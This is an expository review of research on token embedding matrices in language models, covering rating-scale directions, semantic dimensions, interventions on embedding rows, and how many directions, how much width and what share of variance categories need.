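Training adjusts the rows of the embedding matrix together with the rest of the model, and every text the model processes passes through them. If the rows for bird names are similar after training, the model has learned something about how these words are used. A study of the matrix can therefore make claims about the associations a model stores with a word independently of context.

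Comparing a token embedding matrix with human categories can't show how the model represents a word in a sentence. A category missing from the matrix may still exist in the model, because later layers can supply it, as they did in Bochkov's models with frozen embedding matrices.

The human participants judged words without a sentence around them, which is an argument for using the embedding table, but they knew which category the question was about. "Saw" and "block" each have 28 senses in WordNet. A participant who reads "saw" under the heading "tools" knows which sense to consider, while its row in the table has to represent all 28. Half the items have no more than two senses, so ambiguity alone probably doesn't account for the weak results. A fairer test could give the model the item and the category together and examine a later layer, though the result would then depend on the wording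 of the prompt.

To find out whether later layers use the associations stored in the table, we need a separate test in which we change a row and see whether the model's answers change.

### Directions from pairs of antonyms

For their study of rating scales, Kozlowski and colleagues used a recent survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on 40 scales, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. They kept 28 of the scales and dropped those that were too similar to another scale, had ratings that varied too much, or had too few suitable antonyms. They also removed words that were not single tokens, which left 301 words.

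The direction for each scale was built from ten antonym pairs, and each word's score was the cosine similarity between its row in the embedding matrix and that direction. The main results come from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The scores correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales, which means they account for about 9% to 49% of the variance in the ratings. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters gave somewhat weaker results.

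Scales that are correlated in the survey tend to have similar directions in the embedding table. For example, if people tend to rate soft things as kind, the directions for soft and kind tend to point partly the same way. For Gemma 3 12B, the correlation between two scales in the survey predicted the cosine similarity of their directions well (r = 0.76 over all pairs of scales). This comparison doesn't depend on which 301 words the researchers scored, but it does depend on the antonyms, since two scales that share antonyms would have similar directions for that reason alone.

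Kozlowski and colleagues argue that these overlaps are part of the words' meaning. When they whitened the embedding matrix to test this, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. This is consistent with their argument, but whitening also scales up thousands of directions along which tokens barely differ. If many of those directions contain mostly noise, the correlations would fall even if the overlaps had no meaning.

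### Three dimensions

In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and others found that ratings on dozens of scales mostly reduce to three dimensions. They called these evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later surveys in many countries gave similar results.

Kozlowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern by calculating the principal components of the words' 28 scores. The first three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance. If the scores were completely uncorrelated, three components would account for about 11% (3/28), but with only 301 words, chance correlations would raise this to about 16%. The first three components of the human ratings accounted for even more of the variance.

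This percentage is a share of the variance in the 28 scores, not in the whole embedding table. Each row of Gemma 3 12B's embedding table has thousands of coordinates, and the 28 directions capture only a small part of the differences between rows, so the result doesn't mean that three dimensions contain half the meaning in the table.

The components also need interpretation. The table below gives the scales and words that stand out on each:

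| Component | Human ratings | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad–good, sick–healthy; "fraud" and "thief" against "graceful" and "peace" | Bad–good |
| 2 | Passive–active, slow–fast; "lazy" and "soft" against "sword" and "army" | Blank–colourful, bland–savoury; "plain" and "slow" against "spicy" and "fiery" |
| 3 | "Tornado" and "puppies" against "chair" and "box" | Excited–calm, fast–slow; "rapid" and "danger" against "calm" and "slow" |

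The first component is evaluation in both the human ratings and Gemma's embeddings. The scales of the second human component suggest activity, but Kozlowski and colleagues interpret it as potency because of the words that score highest and lowest on it. They call Gemma's second component "vibrancy" and consider its third roughly equivalent to activity. So Gemma's three components don't match Osgood's evaluation, potency and activity one for one.

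A follow-up study of hidden states suggests that this mismatch may not matter much. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested Llama 3 models with 3 and 70 billion parameters on all 360 words and 32 scales. Again, only the first component closely matched its human counterpart. But when they combined and rotated the three dimensions before the comparison, all three matched well. Vibrancy and potency may therefore be different axes through a similar three-dimensional space. However, this method maximizes the match, so some of the agreement would occur by chance, and nobody has applied it to the components from the embedding tables.

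### What happens when a token is shifted

To test whether the model uses these directions, Kozlowski and colleagues changed one word's row at a time. They added a vector along one direction, with 35% of the row's length, and then scaled the row back to its original length. They asked the model which of two antonyms, such as "kind" and "cruel", it associated more with the word. They compared the probabilities of the two answers before and after the change, averaging over ten antonym pairs and both orders of each pair.

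Shifting "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to call it kind. These side effects were larger between scales whose directions were more closely aligned. In Gemma 3 1B, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. They were smaller in the 12B and 27B models, but still clearly increased with alignment.

Part of this follows from geometry. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving a row by 0.35 along one moves it by 0.105 along the other, before rescaling. The experiment also shows that the model's answers follow the geometry. The researchers changed the row for "winter" but not the rows for "kind" and "cruel", so the effect had to pass through the model's layers. This is good evidence that the table matters to what the model does with a word.

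When Kozlowski and Boutyline changed hidden states, the side effects were much smaller in the 70B model than in the 3B model, but the intended effects were also about ten times smaller. The smaller side effects may therefore not mean that larger models keep the scales more separate. The larger model seems to dampen the changes in general, perhaps because it has more layers that can correct them.

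### Why ratings and categories give different results

The two sets of results are compatible because people can give words similar ratings without putting them in the same category. Suppose we score three animals on evaluation, potency and activity:

| | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| puppy | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| vulture | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With these invented scores, the robin is 0.5 from the puppy and 3.2 from the vulture. Clustering by distance in these three dimensions would not group the two birds without including the puppy. Identifying birds requires other information, such as which words occur with "wings", "nest" and "feathers". The table may well contain this information in directions that the 28 scales don't measure.

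An antonym direction picks out one kind of difference, so two words can get the right scores even if their rows differ in many other ways. K-means uses all these differences at once, and irrelevant ones can hide a category. The same embedding matrix can therefore produce weak clusters and scores that correlate well with human ratings.

The choice of words also matters. The 360 words and 20 of the original scales come from a 1958 American study, which chose words that had varied widely on earlier psychological tests. Such a list probably includes many words with strong associations, which are easier to place on scales like good to bad than the names of household objects. The single-token requirement also favours common words.

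A direct test would be to remove the 28 antonym directions from the embedding rows for Rosch's items and run k-means again. If the clusters matched the human categories as well as before, category membership would have to depend mainly on other directions.

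## How many directions a category needs

Removing the 28 rating directions would leave most of the embedding table intact, because its rows have thousands of coordinates. Whether a category could survive in what remains depends on how many directions it needs. That question can mean three things:

- how many directions it takes to give every category its own label
- how many it takes to pick out the members of one category
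- how many hold most of the variance in the table

The answers range from fewer than ten to more than a thousand.

### Labelling and identifying

Seven signs form at most 128 patterns and eight form 256, so Nalagatla's 175 categories would need at least eight signs if no token belonged to two of them. But tokens outside these categories have signs too. Seven signs split GPT-2's 50,257 tokens into groups of about 393 on average, so the months would share a group with hundreds of other tokens. Reducing the average group to about 12 tokens takes 12 signs, and giving every token its own pattern takes 16.

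These are minimums. They assume that all groups are equally large and that no token ever has a wrong sign.

Counting matching signs tolerates errors but takes more coordinates. Suppose that 90% of animals and 40% of other tokens have a plus sign on each of n independent coordinates. (Such a coordinate just reaches the 0.75 threshold in *The Signs Were Always There*.) An animal then matches 0.9n signs on average and another token 0.4n, and the difference between the two counts has a variance of 0.33n. If the difference is roughly normal, the AUC is

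Φ(0.5n / √(0.33n)) = Φ(0.87√n),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Thirteen coordinates give an AUC of 0.999, which in a vocabulary of 250,000 still leaves about 250 other tokens above an average animal. Roughly 26 coordinates leave only one.

In this calculation, the number of coordinates needed depends on how reliable each one is and, more weakly, on the size of the vocabulary. It doesn't depend on the width of the table, although a wider table offers more coordinates to choose from.

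### The reported counts

The studies described so far report counts between 3 and 41, but they counted different things:

| Model or data | Width | Count | What the count refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | 1,152–5,376 | 3 | Principal components that hold 40–55% of the variance in 28 rating scores |
| Word statistics from TinyStories and WikiText | No model | 5–7 | Singular directions whose signs divide 1,000 words into groups |
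| GPT-2 | 768 in the smallest version | 4–6 | Singular directions whose signs divide the vocabulary into groups |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 41 | Raw coordinates that identify one group (median) |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 32 | The same |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 18 | The same |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 18 | The same |

The three components describe only the variance in the 28 scores. Zhao and Thrampoulidis combined five to seven directions to label many groups at once, so their analysis does not show that a single category needs five. Only the counts from 18 to 41 describe single groups. They are medians over groups that the search found without labels, and Nalagatla's 175 hand-made categories may need more or fewer directions.

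Even these medians depend on the threshold, and some of the coordinates may be redundant. One could find how many coordinates a group needs by adding them one at a time, starting with the best, until the AUC on held-out members stopped rising.

### Why the four models don't give a scaling law

The two models with a width of 2,560 have medians of 41 and 32, while the two wider models both have a median of 18. Wider models may represent categories more compactly, but these medians alone don't establish this.

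Vocabulary size fits the pattern just as well. Gemma has about 262,000 tokens, Qwen 3.5-4B has 248,000, Qwen3-32B has 152,000 and Mistral has 32,000. This could affect the medians because the search starts from the 60 tokens whose signs best match a seed token's. Those 60 are the closest 0.02% of Gemma's vocabulary but the closest 0.2% of Mistral's, so Mistral's are probably less similar to the seed and share fewer signs with each other.

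The models also learned from different data, and Gemma uses one table for input and output while Qwen3-32B has two. The search accepted about thirteen times as many groups in Gemma's table as in Mistral's, so the medians describe very different selections of groups. In hidden states, the pattern even reverses. There *The Signs Were Always There* gives a median of 44 coordinates for Gemma and 181 for Qwen3-32B, the widest of the four. (The range of 15 to 106 given earlier for hidden states comes from the same paper, so these medians may also depend on details of the procedure.)

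A fair comparison would vary the width while keeping the vocabulary, the data and the category lists fixed. None of the studies discussed here counts directions per category in such a series. Zhao and Thrampoulidis do propose that a model narrower than its vocabulary keeps the distinctions with the largest singular values. They add that such a model could still represent many categories, because categories come from combinations of directions. That is plausible for labels, since a thousand directions allow far more sign patterns than there are tokens. But a small category would still be lost if the model dropped the only direction that set it apart.

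The Pythia models would suit such a test because they share a vocabulary and differ in width. They also differ in depth, so the test wouldn't completely isolate the effect of width.

### How chance grows with width

Comparisons across embedding widths have to account for chance, because unrelated tokens are more likely to look like a category in a wider matrix. How quickly this effect grows with width depends on what we measure.

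Take 50 random tokens and a coordinate on which half the vocabulary has a plus sign. The share p of the 50 tokens with a plus sign averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/50) = 1/(2√50), or about 0.07. The coordinate's score is (1 + |p − 0.5|)/2. If p lies z standard deviations from 0.5, the score is therefore

0.5 + z / (4√50) ≈ 0.5 + 0.035z.

The best of d coordinates has the largest z. If the coordinates are independent, all d values of |z| stay below a limit x with probability (2Φ(x) − 1)^d. Setting this to 0.5 gives the median of the best score, and setting it to 0.95 gives the 95th percentile:

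| Width | Median of the best score | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.613 | 0.638 |
| 2,560 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| 5,120 | 0.635 | 0.656 |
| 25,600 | 0.648 | 0.668 |

*The Signs Were Always There* measured the 95th percentile with 100 random sets per model and found 0.631 for Gemma, 0.646 for Qwen 3.5-4B, 0.648 for Qwen3-32B and 0.651 for Mistral. These values appear to come from hidden states. They are at or slightly below the predictions, which we would expect if some coordinates are correlated or have one sign for most of the vocabulary. The best coordinates for real categories averaged 0.854 to 0.877, about ten standard deviations above 0.5, so chance can't explain them at any realistic width.

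The number of coordinates that pass a fixed threshold by chance grows in direct proportion to the width. With 11 anchors, the median in the held-out test on Gemma, a balanced coordinate reaches 0.75 only if all 11 have the same sign. This happens by chance on one coordinate in 1,024, so a meaningless set would average 2.5 such coordinates at a width of 2,560 and five at 5,120. Any trend in the number of coordinates per category would need a correction for this, especially for small categories.

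The separation expected by chance also grows quickly with width if we can choose any direction instead of a raw coordinate. In the earlier example of a random table, the twelve arbitrary rows scored about √(d/12) along the direction of their average. This score rises from 6.5 at a width of 512 to 14.6 at 2,560, while the best score among the other rows hardly changes. A large separation on the tokens used to build a direction is therefore even weaker evidence in a wide model than in a narrow one.

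### How many directions hold the variance

The variance count depends on whether we weight tokens by frequency. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) derived the weighted case in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, a study of training with low-precision numbers. They assume a version of Zipf's law in which the frequency of the k-th most common token is proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1. They also assume that every token's embedding has length 1 and that different embeddings are nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of around 1/√d.

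If the embeddings were exactly perpendicular, each token would have its own principal direction, and the variance along it would equal the token's frequency. Huang and colleagues show that near-perpendicular embeddings behave similarly. The variance along the k-th direction falls as k^(−α), so the singular value, which is proportional to the square root of the variance, falls as k^(−α/2). For large k, the directions blend into a background of roughly equal variance.

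With α = 1.1 and GPT-2's vocabulary, the 36 most common tokens account for half of all occurrences, so about 36 directions would hold half of the variance. These directions would mostly belong to function words and punctuation. This calculation applies to the embeddings a language model receives as it reads text, where "the" appears many times, but the embedding matrix has only one row for "the". If we count each row once, frequency no longer matters, and the variance in this idealised model is spread almost evenly over all directions. The idealised model also has no categories, since "December" is no closer to "January" than to "the".

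Real output tables fall between these extremes. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) computed the principal directions of output tables without centring, weighting rows equally and using tokens from only one language. In eight models, the leading tenth of the directions held 26% to 40% of the variance (here, the sum of squares), and the last tenth held 1.5% to 2.6%.

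Their results also allow a comparison across widths. For random directions, they report how much of the table's variance we must include, starting from the leading direction, to cover half of the direction's squared length. A random direction is spread evenly over all the principal directions, so this is simply the variance held by the leading half of them. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was:

| Model | Width | Directions in the leading half | Share of variance |
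|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 448 | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 768 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 1,024 | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 1,792 | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 2,560 | 79.0% |

As the embedding table gets wider, its variance spreads over many more directions, though they make up a slightly smaller share of the total. The added coordinates are therefore in use, but we can't tell from these figures whether they hold finer distinctions between categories, information about single tokens or noise left over from the random starting values.

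### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

A table of width d can hold only d exactly perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Under the *superposition hypothesis*, networks use nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have coordinates.

Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a cosine similarity above ε in absolute value with probability at most about 2e^(−dε²/2). We can therefore draw around e^(dε²/4) random vectors before any pair is likely to exceed that similarity. At a width of 4,096, this gives about 6 × 10^17 vectors for ε = 0.2 but only about 4,000 for ε = 0.09. More vectors than that can fit in the second case, because a space of this width has room for 4,096 perpendicular vectors.

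Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, argues that formulas for random vectors greatly underestimate how many directions a trained model can hold. Guha proposes a formula based on the ratio of the number of vectors to the width, which cut the prediction error by two orders of magnitude. Guha sets ε to the mean cosine similarity between all pairs of rows in a model's input table, plus two standard deviations, and assumes that pairs above this level have a real relationship, as "cat" and "cats" do.

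Among dozens of open models, one group had ε above 0.2 and another had ε below 0.1. Models in the first group were generally narrower, and nearly all used the same embedding table for input and output. Guha concludes that the second group uses superposition in its embeddings and the first doesn't. Larger models tended to have a smaller ε, which Guha suggests may reflect a trade-off between capacity and stability.

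Both patterns may have simpler explanations. The average similarity in the first group was between 0.1 and 0.9, which could happen because the average row is far from zero, even if the tokens are arranged around it in the same way. Subtracting the average row from each table first would show how much of the difference remains. The trend with size may be partly geometric, since the same formula gives 2/√d for random rows of width d, which falls from 0.07 at a width of 768 to 0.02 at 8,192.

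The capacity is an upper limit on the total number of directions in a model, including those for input embeddings, output rows and later features, so we can't work out from it how many directions animals take up. Guha suggests that "cat" and "dog" might both lean towards a common "animal" direction, but calls this speculative. Meaningful directions also needn't be perpendicular, since "soft" and "kind" overlap in Gemma's table.

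### The width needed to predict several tokens

After "The meeting is in", any of the twelve months could come next. To make them equally likely, the output table must give all twelve the same score and every other token a lower one. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) find that a table of width 2k is enough to do this for every possible set of k tokens, if the rest of the network can produce whatever final vector is needed.

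For k = 1, the result means that two coordinates are enough for any vocabulary. If all the tokens lie around a circle and the final vector points at the one to predict, that token has the highest score. Four coordinates are enough to select any pair of tokens, and 24 are enough to select any set of twelve.

The arrangement is very sensitive to small errors in the final vector. With 50,000 tokens on a circle of radius 1 and a final vector of length 1, the correct token's score would be only about 8 × 10^(−9) higher than its neighbours' scores. Raising this gap to 1 would require a final vector more than 100 million long. Zucchet and colleagues therefore also study the case in which the final vectors contain small errors. The required width is then proportional to k log(V/k). For twelve tokens out of 50,000, the logarithm contributes a factor of about 8, in addition to the constant of proportionality.

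A category can need less width than this, because the requirement covers every set of twelve tokens, including one made up of "May", "otter", a semicolon and nine others with nothing in common. If a model only had to choose between fixed categories that don't overlap, it could put all the members of each category at the same point on the circle, and two coordinates would again be enough.

Zucchet and colleagues also estimate how many contexts an output table can handle at once if the context vectors are random. The number is proportional to dV/k, so a context that allows twelve tokens uses about twelve times as much capacity as one that allows a single token. Both results concern the output table and the vectors it receives, not a separate input table.

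### Variance between categories and within them

Telling the months apart from other words is only part of what a model has to do, because it must also choose between "June" and "July". Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured how much variance goes to each task in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The measurements are from hidden states near the output, which Abrahao grouped by the token that came next in the text. For each token, this gives an average vector and a spread around it. The total variance then splits exactly into three parts:

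- variation between different contexts that precede the same token
- variation between the averages of tokens in the same category
- variation between the averages of categories

Abrahao formed ten categories by running k-means on the token averages. Results for four of the models are:

| Model | Same token, different contexts | Tokens in the same category | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
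| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

Categories accounted for 4% to 12% of the variance in 13 of the 14 models. In GPT-2 XL, whose token averages nearly all point the same way, they accounted for 28%. The share did not consistently rise or fall with model size, although the largest model had about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

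An embedding table has one row per token, so it contains no variation between contexts. If we leave that variation out, categories account for 46% to 60% of the remaining variance in every model except GPT-2 XL. Ten category averages span at most nine directions after centring, so nine directions or fewer would hold about half of the variance between tokens. K-means chooses its groups to make this share large, so a large share does not by itself show that the models have a compact code for categories. When Abrahao ran k-means on random points with the same overall spread in each direction as the token averages, the separation in real models was only 1.1 to 1.75 times as strong as in the random points. The averages are also weighted by frequency, and these runs covered only 500 to 560 common tokens. With about 25,000 tokens, the share falls to between 33% and 53%, again without GPT-2 XL.

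Abrahao also proves that a two-token category can't shrink to a point in these hidden states if context affects which token comes next. The relative probability of the two tokens depends on the final vector's position along the difference between their output rows, so the final vectors must vary along that line. They must vary more when context gives more information about which of the two comes next. In line with this, the spread between token averages was larger in categories where context mattered more, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.85 when there were more than ten categories. A category therefore needs directions for the differences between its members as well as for what they share.

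One of Abrahao's tests used the output table directly. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared entries. For any division of the table into categories, that sum splits into two parts:

Σ ‖w_c‖² = Σ n_k ‖w̄_k‖² + Σ ‖w_c − w̄_k‖²

Here w_c is a token's row, w̄_k is the average row of its category, and n_k is the number of tokens in the category. Lengthening the average row of a category with 1,000 tokens therefore adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as the same change for a category with ten. The theory predicts shorter average rows for larger categories, and Abrahao found this in all 24 combinations of model, vocabulary and number of categories tested. But averaging alone could have the same effect, because the length of the average of n unrelated rows shrinks as 1/√n. Random groups of the same sizes would be a useful comparison.

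### The category share during training

In artificial languages, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis saw categories emerge early and then fade. Abrahao tracked the category share of variance during the training of real language models, again in hidden states. In Pythia, this share rose from about 3% to a peak of 15–21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. In four of the six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

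A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model followed a similar course. Its share was 20.1% after about a billion tokens, 8.3% after 21 billion, 12.4% after 1.3 trillion, and 10.8% at the end of the main stage of training. Abrahao set four criteria for this test in advance, and the model met three.

So the share of variation that comes from categories falls in language models too, but the categories don't disappear. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that the model separates categories less well, because the share drops whenever variation between contexts grows faster than variation between categories. This may be why human similarity ratings matched Pythia 12B's embedding tables steadily through most of training, while the category share in the hidden states of smaller Pythia models rose and then fell.

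### Do categories lie along the leading directions?

A search that uses only the first few principal directions can find a category only if the category affects them. Acharya and colleagues tested this for 27 contrasts, such as male and female, country and capital, or a verb and its past tense. Only seven were semantic, and the others concerned grammar or translation between languages.

For each contrast, one study averaged the differences between paired words, once using hidden states from the final layer and once using rows of the output table. It then compared each resulting direction with the principal directions of the output table. The hidden states and the table rows gave opposite results.

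The hidden-state directions lay mostly along the embedding table's low-variance directions. On average across 17 models, the principal directions needed to cover half of a hidden-state direction's squared length held 93% of the table's variance, compared with 76% for a random direction. The difference was close to zero in two Llama models and reversed in OLMoE. It was present at every size in the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with no clear trend.

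Subtracting one word's hidden state from another's cancels whatever they share, and this alone could remove the high-variance part. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features from sparse autoencoders and with trained classifiers. They measured the area between a direction's cumulative curve and an even spread over the variance, which is negative when the direction leans towards the low-variance end. The classifiers' directions scored −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B, but random directions scored −0.175, so this is very weak support.

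Contrasts between rows of the output table showed the opposite tendency, scoring from +0.046 to +0.103 in four models, while differences between random pairs of tokens scored from −0.071 to −0.124. The random pairs probably scored below zero because the table was not centred. Its leading direction may mostly follow the average row, which cancels when one row is subtracted from another. A rough estimate from Miyashita's singular values is that the average row accounts for 22% of Gemma 2 2B's sum of squares. If so, random pairs should score about −0.11, which is close to the measured −0.117.

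The gap between the word pairs and the random pairs is good evidence that these contrasts lie partly along the table's leading directions, but it doesn't show that those directions are semantic. For example, past-tense forms and their base forms often differ in frequency, so a leading direction that reflected frequency would produce some of the same gap. Testing pairs in which both words are about equally frequent would help separate the effect of meaning from that of frequency.

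Acharya and colleagues suggest that high-variance directions are mainly for syntax and that models move concepts to lower-variance directions, where they interfere with it less. When they trained classifiers to recognise 13 parts of speech in hidden states, those using the leading tenth of the directions were more accurate than those using the last tenth in six of eight models, but the differences were small. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 55.4% with the leading tenth, 50.6% with the last tenth and 52.6% with random subspaces of the same size, but 81.3% with all directions. The last tenth was nearly as informative as the leading tenth, although it held only 1.6% of the table's variance.
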